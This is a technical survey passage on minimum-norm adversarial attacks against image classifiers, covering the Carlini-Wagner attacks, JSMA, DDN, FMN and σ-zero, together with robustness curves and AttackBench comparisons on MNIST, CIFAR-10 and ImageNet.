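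Raising c further changes nothing in this example, because h stays at zero past the boundary and moving farther would only add distance. The cross-entropy penalty keeps falling past the boundary, which is why the L-BFGS attack went as far as 0.48 when the distance had too little weight. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says the advantage of the margin loss is that, once the image has the target label, only the distance is left to minimise.

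On a real network, a large c can produce a larger perturbation than necessary. Gradient descent starts by moving in the direction that reduces h fastest, almost ignoring the distance, and can end up at a distant part of the boundary. When Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations. They therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

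The search for c has to run separately for each image. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best c for MNIST images, which ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values.

### Keeping pixels valid

L-BFGS has a version that handles limits on pixel values, but most optimisers used for neural networks do not support such limits. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixel values within the limits when using these optimisers.

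- **Projected descent** clips the image after every step. This can confuse an optimiser with momentum, because the clipping changes the image without changing the optimiser's record of where it was heading.
- **Clipped descent** lets the variables go out of range and clips them only inside the objective. A variable that has gone far out of range then has a derivative of zero in h, so the optimiser gets no sign that bringing it back would help.
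- **A change of variable** replaces each pixel value with a function that can never leave the range.

They chose the third for the final attack. For each pixel value it introduces an unrestricted variable uᵢ and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. The toy input (0.6, 0.2) becomes u = (0.20, −0.69), and the attack can then change u freely. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite u, so the implementation adjusts the scaling slightly. Pixels near black or white also respond slowly to changes in u, because the derivative of a pixel value v with respect to its u is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only 0.002 at v = 0.001. Adam's adaptive steps can partly compensate for this.

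Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster. It got within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time. For the comparison of objectives below, Carlini and Wagner nevertheless ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c. In outline, the attack is:

```
choose a starting value of c
repeat for each step of the search over c:
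    u ← the values for which ½(tanh(u) + 1) = x
    repeat for each Adam step:
        x′ ← ½(tanh(u) + 1)
        L ← ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · h(x′)
        update u using the gradient of L with respect to u
    if C(x′) = t: save x′ if it is the closest so far, and lower c
    otherwise: raise c
return the saved image, rounded to whole pixel values
```

Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, so the attacker can start it from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

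Rounding comes last because an 8-bit image can store only 256 levels per value. The toy solution (0.48, 0.36) corresponds to levels 122.4 and 91.8, which round to 122 and 92. That gives f = −2/255, just past the boundary, but rounding can as easily push an image back to its original label. The effect is too large to ignore on CIFAR-10, where moving all 3,072 values in an image by half a level gives an L2 length of 0.11, and the attack's perturbations averaged only 0.17 for the easiest target.

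If rounding weakens the attack, Carlini and Wagner restore it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which always worked in their experiments. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which has little effect on an FGSM step of 0.1.

### The confidence parameter

With the objective above, the attack stops caring about the label as soon as the target class draws level with its nearest rival. An attacker who wants a more confident mistake can replace the zero with −κ:

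h(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

The penalty now keeps falling until the target's logit leads by κ. On the toy classifier, setting κ = 0.5 moves the point to f = −0.5, which takes a perturbation of (−0.18, 0.24), with length 0.3 instead of 0.2. The target's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when measuring distances. In a separate test of a defended network, they used larger values, which produce adversarial examples that are more likely to transfer.

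For an untargeted attack, Rony and colleagues give the matching formula, max(Z_y − Z_other, −κ), where y is the original label and Z_other is the largest logit among the other classes.

### Seven objectives compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives, including the margin loss, with all three ways of keeping pixels valid. The table gives the average L2 distance on MNIST for randomly chosen target labels, with the success rate in brackets. "Smoothed" means that softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), replaces max(z, 0), which has a sharp corner.

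| Objective | Change of variable | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Difference in probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Difference in probabilities, smoothed | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
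| Difference in logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Difference in logits, smoothed | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The averages cover successful attacks only, so the 3.22 in the second row comes from the easier 44% of cases. All the distances are larger than those in the main results below, where the L2 attack averaged 1.76 for random targets on MNIST. The ranking is therefore more useful than the distances themselves. The fifth objective is hard to interpret because its printed formula, −log(2p − 2), takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.

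The difference in logits was the best objective overall. Projected descent and the change of variable both kept pixel values within their limits, and projected descent found slightly smaller perturbations for random targets. With the good objectives, the choice between the two methods made little difference.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results to changes in an objective's slope between the original image and the adversarial example. They followed the straight line between the two for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly (correlation above 0.9). The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary.

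No single c works along all of such a path. At the start, c has to be very large for the penalty to move the image. Once the slope steepens, the same c overwhelms the distance term, and gradient descent takes the fastest route to the target. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, around the original images and ½ at the closest adversarial examples. For the objective based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was about a million. The difference in logits changes at a nearly constant rate, so one c can keep the two terms balanced throughout.

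They apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it fits the untargeted form better than the targeted one. In the untargeted case, as Rony and colleagues describe, a trained network often gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, so the loss starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack. The targeted loss, −ln p(t), is steepest at the start, when p(t) is small. On the toy classifier, its slope with respect to f is 0.73 at the original input and 0.5 at the boundary.

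The table supports this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, though it needed about 25% more distance than the difference in logits did, while the three objectives that flatten out near the original image often failed. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is true only if failures are ignored, and even then not in every column.

The source of the 25% is less clear. With two classes, cross-entropy and the smoothed difference in logits are the same function apart from a constant, and the smoothed version did almost as well as the sharp one. With ten classes, cross-entropy also pushes down every other class in proportion to its probability, which may add to the distance. The experiment does not separate these effects.

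### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so it changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient. The main earlier attack under this norm was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tested it on MNIST in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA starts with the unmodified image and greedily picks pixels to change.

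At each step, JSMA computes the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For a pair of pixels p and q, let α be the sum of their two derivatives for the target class, and β the sum of their derivatives for all the other classes. The attack considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, so that brightening both pixels raises the target's output and lowers the total for the other classes. It picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ, sets both pixels to full brightness and repeats. It stops when the classifier assigns the target label, or when it hits a limit on the number of changed pixels or runs out of pixels to change. A second version darkens pixels instead.

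Papernot and colleagues search over pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but the pair meets both, with α = 4.5 and β = −5.9. Such derivatives are possible with logits but not with softmax probabilities, which always sum to one. With softmax, β is therefore always −α, and the rule reduces to choosing the largest positive α.

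On a LeNet network, JSMA made the network output the chosen label 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Each example took less than a second to generate. The attacker needs the architecture and weights, but not the training data.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the other direction. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and shrinks that set:

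1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels still allowed to change.
2. For each of these pixels, multiply its change by the gradient of h at the adversarial example. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the attack.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

On the toy classifier, the L2 solution (−0.12, 0.16) lowers f by 0.36 through x₁ and by 0.64 through x₂. Because x₁ contributes less, the attack freezes it at 0.6 and runs again with x₂ alone, which has to rise by 0.25 to reach the boundary. Freezing x₂ too would leave nothing to change, so the final perturbation changes only x₂.

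Each round begins from the previous solution, which saves a lot of computation. The attack starts c at a very small value, such as 10⁻⁴, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds, which is simpler than a full search over c. Freezing the pixel that changed least is simpler than estimating contributions, but it led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The method is greedy, so a different, smaller set of pixels may exist.

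For random targets, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. JSMA changed 56 and 58 using logits, and 45 and 110 using probabilities. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because a 299 by 299 image with three colour values per pixel has about 36 billion pairs of values to search. The L0 attack succeeded on every ImageNet image, changing an average of 410 pixels for a random target. That is more pixels than on MNIST but a smaller share of the image, about 0.5% compared with 2%.

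Papernot and colleagues found that when JSMA started from an entirely black image, it produced recognisable digits for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner's attacks produced no recognisable digits from a black image under any of the three norms. A classifier can therefore label an image a 3 even when a person would not see a 3 in it.

### The L∞ attack

The L∞ norm has a gradient, but it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The norm penalises only the first, so gradient descent shrinks that change while the second can grow. On the next step their roles reverse. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent on this norm alternated in this way and produced very poor results.

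Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·h(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds a solution in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. The attack sets c by the same doubling rule as the L0 attack.

The toy classifier's minimum L∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. After 18 reductions τ is 0.150, and a solution still exists. No solution exists at the next value, 0.135, so the attack stops with a largest change of at most 0.150. Cutting the threshold by a tenth each time saves steps, but the result can be up to about 11% above the minimum even if every optimisation is perfect.

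Local minima add to the error. Carlini and colleagues had used an exact solver to measure a gap of about 12% on a tiny MNIST network. They found the same average gap on an adversarially trained version of that network, where the solver completed its proof in 81 of 90 cases. The errors clustered by image. For one handwritten 9, the true minimum was 21% to 47% smaller than the attack's result, depending on the target. Gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example.

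Random starting steps did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to find it. An attacker doesn't know that direction in advance, so this mainly shows that gradient descent can repeatedly miss better solutions nearby.

### Results on undefended networks

The next table gives average L2 distances for ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To compare with DeepFool, which accepts any wrong label, Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class and kept the closest result. On ImageNet they targeted only a sample of 100 classes.

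| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.6 times as long as those of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on MNIST, 5 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times as long on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 and L2 distances as 2 to 10 times smaller than the best earlier ones, which overstates the L2 improvement on MNIST.

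The CIFAR-10 gap may also be somewhat exaggerated. That network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already mislabels needs no change in the easiest-target test. If a fifth of the distances are zero, the average for the rest is about 0.21, which is still far below 0.85.

Rony and colleagues later compared the attacks on similar networks and found much smaller differences. They used DeepFool from the Foolbox library and ran the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack once per image.

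| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.97 (75.4% success) | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 (99.7%) | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | 0.38 (98.5%) | 0.47 |

DeepFool did almost as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet, although the averages exclude images on which it failed. The reversal on ImageNet probably comes partly from running the Carlini-Wagner attack once, untargeted, instead of targeting 100 classes and keeping the best result. Carlini and Wagner describe a single untargeted run as more efficient but often less accurate.

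The results also depend on the network. On a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, Rony and colleagues measured distances of 0.51 for DeepFool and 0.13 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, a gap nearly as large as the original one. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the distances were 4.96 and 2.08. DeepFool does well on some networks and badly on others, so the Carlini-Wagner attack is the safer choice.

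The L∞ results are closer. Each cell below gives the average distance for the Carlini-Wagner attack, followed by that for the iterative sign attack. For the iterative sign attack, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget that worked.

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.023 |
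| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.006 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

In their abstract, Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones. This is not true on CIFAR-10, where the iterative sign attack needed a smaller change for the easiest target. The two attacks tied on ImageNet for the easiest target. The Carlini-Wagner attack won the other seven comparisons and always reached its target, while the iterative sign attack missed 1% to 2% of the harder targets on ImageNet. The coarse steps in τ may explain part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but the 18% gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

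A single step of the fast gradient sign method often failed to produce a chosen label. For random targets, it succeeded 42% of the time on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, however large a perturbation was allowed.

Carlini and Wagner also write that they can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes its brightness by one level, or 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average results support this only for the easiest target label. A random target took a change of about 1.5 levels, and the hardest took about 2.5. Changes this small are still very hard to see.

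### Cost and assumptions

The attacks assume white-box access, including to the logits. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative sign attack. They argued that the slower speed did not matter to a real attacker, since no attack took more than a few minutes per image. Speed matters more to someone who wants to test thousands of images or generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

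Rony and colleagues ran the L2 attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. It computed about 54,000 gradients per image on average on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet, where 1,000 images took over 35 hours on one graphics card. Papernot and colleagues suggest fixing c to save time in the documentation of the CleverHans library. But Rony and colleagues found that with c fixed and 100 steps, the attack reached the hardest target on only 31.7% of MNIST images, even after they had tuned c and the step size for the dataset. Four runs with different values of c, totalling 100 steps, reached it on 69.9%.

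Their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does not use c. It takes a step along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy loss, then rescales the perturbation to a set length. If the current image fools the network, the attack makes that length 5% shorter for the next step, and otherwise 5% longer. The size of the gradient no longer affects the step, so cross-entropy's changing slope is not a problem.

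With 100 steps, DDN's average distance on MNIST was 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DDN averaged 0.38, compared with 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner. It took less than 10 minutes to attack 1,000 ImageNet images but failed on 0.4% of them.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks do especially poorly when computation is tightly limited. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Most Carlini-Wagner implementations use 10,000 steps for each c by default, so the researchers had to shorten both the runs and the search for c. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the attack then scored 62.5% of the best possible result, which put it among the five worst attacks. The iterative sign attack scored 94.6%, and even the single-step sign attack, with a search for the best budget, scored 62.9%.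 Some Carlini-Wagner implementations also waste passes by computing the gradients of the two logits separately when one backward pass would be enough.

Newer minimum-norm attacks have largely taken over this role. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of attacks that includes DDN and σ-zero, the top-ranked L0 attack in AttackBench, but none of the three Carlini-Wagner attacks. Researchers still use the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack as an additional check. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* ran it alongside AutoAttack in 2025.

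## Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations compared

An attack can look for an error within a fixed budget or for the smallest perturbation that causes one, and the number of steps it takes is a separate choice. The type of problem alone therefore does not determine how fast or strong an attack is. Among fixed-budget attacks, FGSM takes one step and PGD can take 1,000. Among minimum-norm attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attacks take thousands of steps, but DeepFool needs only one on a linear classifier, where its first step reaches the nearest boundary.

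The table lists the main attacks so far. "Either" means that the attack has targeted and untargeted forms.

| Attack | Norm | Target | Gradients per image | Settings to choose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞, L2 | Either | One | ε | Image within ε |
| Basic iterative method | L∞ | Either | One per step | ε, step size, steps | Image within ε |
| PGD | L∞, L2 | Either | One per step, for each restart | ε, step size, steps, restarts | Image within ε |
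| MultiTargeted | L∞ | Untargeted | One per step, for each wrong class and restart | Same as PGD | Image within ε |
| SDM | L∞ | Untargeted | One per step | ε, cycles, stages, steps | Image within ε |
| L-BFGS | L2 | Targeted | Many, for each value of c | Range of c | Adversarial example and its distance |
| DeepFool | L2, L∞ | Untargeted | One per class, for each iteration | Overshoot, iteration limit | Adversarial example and its distance |
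| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | Untargeted | One per class, for each iteration | Iterations, restarts, overshoot | Adversarial example and its distance |
| SuperDeepFool | L2 | Untargeted | Same as DeepFool, plus one per correction | Iteration limit | Adversarial example and its distance |
| JSMA | L0 | Targeted | One per class, for each pair of pixels changed | Limit on changed pixels | Adversarial example and its pixel count |
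| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | Either | One per step, for each value of c | κ, steps, range of c | Adversarial example and its distance |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | L0 | Targeted | One per step, for each c and each round of freezing | κ, steps, starting c | Adversarial example and its pixel count |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | L∞ | Targeted | One per step, for each c and threshold | κ, steps, starting c | Adversarial example and its distance |

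The minimum-norm problem is harder than the fixed-budget one. Rony and colleagues point out that a fixed-budget attacker can enforce the size limit by projection, because the nearest point within the budget is easy to compute. Nobody has a comparable formula for the nearest misclassified image, so the attacks in the lower half of the table instead use a penalty, a flat approximation of the boundary or a greedy search.

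### From distances to robust accuracy

Suppose a minimum-norm attack under L∞ finds distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 for five images that the model classifies correctly. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can fool the model on the first three, so the model's robust accuracy is 40%. The same distances give 80% at 4/255 and 20% at 16/255, without running the attack again.

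A plot of robust accuracy against ε is called a robustness curve, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed as an easily understood picture of a model's robustness. If d(x) is the distance found for image x, then

ρ(ε) = the share of images for which d(x) > ε

An image has a distance of zero if the model already mislabels it and an infinite distance if the attack fails on it. The area under the curve equals the average distance, which is 0.04 for the five images. Because an attack can only overestimate a distance, the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every ε.

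Rony and colleagues plotted such curves for three kinds of network. They ran DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and their own attack, DDN, on each image and kept the adversarial example closest to the original. The table gives robust accuracy at two L2 budgets per dataset.

| Training | MNIST, ε = 1.5 | MNIST, ε = 2 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.8% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
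| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 67.3% | 38.6% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
| DDN | 87.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The DDN-trained networks did best at every budget, but the test favoured them because they had been trained on L2 perturbations, while Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L∞ ones.

A weak attack inflates the measured accuracy along the whole curve. If DeepFool had been the only attack used, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would have appeared to keep 38.3% accuracy at ε = 0.5 instead of 0.1%.

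### From budgets to distances

Conversely, running a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and taking the smallest one that works gives an estimate of the distance. AttackBench (Cinà et al.) starts at ε = 1/255 for L∞ and doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one budget that works and one that fails. It then uses binary search between the two. The whole search consists of ten runs.

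FGSM on the toy classifier shows how much precision this loses. The attack fails at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 over 255 and succeeds at 64/255. The remaining three runs succeed at 48/255 and 40/255 but fail at 36/255, so the estimate is 40/255, or 0.157. The true minimum is 1/7, or 0.143.

The search also assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but a single large step can jump over a misclassified region that a smaller step would have reached.

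Ten runs also have to share the available computation. Even so, Auto-PGD, designed for fixed budgets, tied with DDN for the best L2 score on CIFAR-10.

### Adjusting the budget at every step

Running a complete attack at each budget wastes effort, because most of those budgets are far from the right one. DDN instead changes the budget after every gradient step:

```
ε ← 1, δ ← 0, x′ ← x
repeat for each step:
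    g ← gradient of J(θ, x′, y) with respect to the input
    δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂
    if C(x′) ≠ y: ε ← 0.95 · ε
    otherwise: ε ← 1.05 · ε
    x′ ← x + ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
    clip x′ to [0, 1] and round it to whole pixel values
return the closest x′ that fooled the model
```

The step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 during the attack. On the toy classifier, ignoring rounding, the direction is right from the start, so only the length has to change. The length shrinks by 5% per step, from 1.05 to 0.2034 at step 33. The next length, 0.1932, is too short to change the label. The attack then alternates between success and failure, with the length growing by 5% after each failure and shrinking by 5% after each success. Together, the two changes multiply the length by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each successful perturbation is slightly shorter than the last. By step 45 the length is 0.2004, close to the minimum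 of 0.2.

Rony and colleagues chose a 5% reduction with 8-bit images in mind. A hundred consecutive reductions shrink the perturbation's length from 1 to about 0.006. At roughly that length, rounding leaves a change of one brightness level in a single value. With 100 steps, DDN's average distance on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 0.150, compared with 0.154 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which computed about 36,000 gradients per image.

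DDN works only under L2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Their attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), has two parts in each iteration. The first adjusts the budget:

- If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, it sets ε to the current size of δ plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's.
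- If it has found one before but the current image no longer fools the model, it increases ε by a small fraction.
- If the current image fools the model, it reduces ε by that fraction, or to the size of the smallest successful perturbation if that is lower.

The second part takes a normalised gradient step on the difference in logits, then projects the perturbation δ back if its norm exceeds ε. Under L0, projection keeps only the ε largest changes. The step size and the fraction by which ε changes both shrink over time, so the image settles near the decision boundary.

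On the toy classifier, FMN's first estimate of ε is 1/5 = 0.2, which is already the minimum, whereas DDN needed 33 steps to get within 2% of it. FMN also lets δ be smaller than ε, while DDN always rescales it to exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that this rescaling prevents an attack from exploring properly under other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), sets no limit on δ at the start so that the attack can explore freely.

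Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with earlier attacks, including one by Brendel and Bethge (BB) that starts from an image with the wrong label and follows the boundary towards the original. They allowed about 1,000 forward passes per run and kept the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. These are the median distances on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues' public challenge:

| Norm | FMN | DDN | Carlini-Wagner | FAB | BB |
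|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 8 | – | – | – | 8 |
| L1 | 3.04 | – | – | 4.79 | 3.75 |
| L2 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| L∞ | 0.032 | – | – | 0.033 | 0.032 |

FMN has a clear advantage only under L1. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that it merely rivals the other attacks under L2 and L∞, and on an MNIST network with certified training, DDN found a smaller median L2 perturbation (0.79) than FMN (0.94). FMN is less sensitive to its settings than some of the other attacks. When every image had to share the same settings, its median L2 perturbation on the CIFAR-10 network rose to 0.67 and Carlini-Wagner's rose to 0.86, while DDN's was 0.66.

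FMN also beat PGD in five of six comparisons at budgets fixed in advance, where PGD should have the advantage, and tied in the other. On a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, FMN fooled the model on 65.8% of images within an L2 budget of 0.15, and PGD on 61.7%. Both attacks had 1,000 queries per image and settings tuned on only 20 images, so better tuning might have helped PGD.

### Penalties that tune themselves

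Other attacks keep the penalty but remove the slow search for c. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) adapts a standard method for constrained optimisation. Its attack, ALMA, updates the penalty's weight at every step. The weight rises while the model still gives the correct label and falls once the model misclassifies the image. Sudden jumps in the weight made the attack unstable, so ALMA averages the weight over recent steps. On one MNIST image, this averaging reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA needs no projection onto a norm ball, so it also works with measures designed to match human vision, such as a standard colour-difference formula.

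The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

σ-zero approximates the L0 norm with a sum in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Gradient descent on this sum tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which would count as a full change under the real L0 norm, so σ-zero resets any change below a threshold to zero after every step. It raises the threshold while the model misclassifies the image and lowers it otherwise.

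The attack needs no constant to balance the two goals. It divides the approximate count by the number of values in the image, so this term never exceeds 1. If the label is still correct, it adds a penalty of 1 plus the gap in logits. The objective is therefore never higher for an adversarial example than for a correctly classified image.

### AttackBench

Papers that introduce attacks usually differ in which models they test and how much computation they use. AttackBench limits each of its 102 implementations to 2,000 passes per image and uses a common set of five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

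The smallest distances that any attack found form a best-known robustness curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's optimality score on a model is

(ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

where ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best-known curve. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The overall score is the average over models.

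If the five distances above are the best known, ε₀ is 0.09 and A* is 0.04. Another attack might find distances of 0.01, 0.03, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.12. The last distance is capped at ε₀, so A is 0.046 and the score is 0.044/0.05, or 88%.

The score depends heavily on the most robust image. If both attacks had needed a distance of 0.5 for the last image and the other distances had stayed the same, the score would have been 98%. Small differences between scores near 100% can therefore correspond to sizeable differences in distance on most images.

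The next table shows the two best attacks under each norm on CIFAR-10. PDPGD is another minimum-norm attack. Targeted Auto-PGD tries several wrong classes as targets and keeps the best result.

| Norm | Best | Second |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% each | – |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

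Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Members of the AttackBench team helped design σ-zero and DDN, but the benchmark is public and its score uses only measured distances.

DeepFool averaged between 32% and 41% under L2, depending on the library. The Foolbox version scored 67.2% on the undefended network but 0.9% on a network whose defence makes gradients unreliable. FAB, which uses the same kind of linear estimate, scored between 86% and 97% on the other four networks but 1.2% on this one. DDN still scored 83.2% there. An attack that relies on the exact slope to judge distance seems more fragile here than one that uses only the gradient's direction.

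The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack ranked outside the top five. Its versions averaged between about 65% and 82% across the five CIFAR-10 models. The best version reached 96.0% on the undefended network, so the attack remains strong there even with far fewer steps than it normally uses.

Differences between libraries were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before the search could try small budgets. On ImageNet under L2, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2%, while a version in another library, which uses a different loss by default, scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

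BB did well in Pintor and colleagues' tests, but its Foolbox version was among the worst in AttackBench, with an L2 score of 30.9%. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Pintor and colleagues started BB from a real image of another class, while AttackBench used the default settings, under which the attack failed on more than 60% of images.

Some of the scores for failed attacks look wrong. On the undefended network, one library's Auto-PGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradients and had a success rate of 5.2%, yet its L2 score is 66.2%, when by the formula it should be close to zero. The scores at the top of the ranking are more reliable, since most of those attacks succeeded on all or nearly all images.

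### Curves that cross

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so a combination should do better than any single one. Scionis and colleagues built combinations in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). Starting with an empty set, they repeatedly added a new attack or gave more computation to one already in the set, choosing the option that raised the average optimality score most per additional query (one forward or backward pass). They used limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

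They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows the number of test models on which the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack.

| Norm | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 |

The L2 result is the most convincing. The combination lowered robust accuracy at the usual ε by another 1.5 percentage points on average, and the 4,000-query version already matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models tested under L2. Under L∞, AutoAttack was stronger at the usual ε by an average of 0.2 points.

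The whole-curve result under L∞ is less certain. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where a robustness curve flattens as it falls, the line between two tested budgets lies above the curve and makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Most of the score gaps under L∞ are well below one percentage point, small enough for this error to matter.

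Scionis and colleagues then measured curves for all 30 models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. To rank the models without choosing an ε, they divided the area under each model's curve by the area for an imaginary model that has, for every image, the largest distance found on any real one. The ranking can differ greatly from the one at a single budget, as these four CIFAR-10 models show under L2:

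| Norm used in training | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Rank of 20 | Whole-curve score | Rank of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| L∞ | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5% | 8 |
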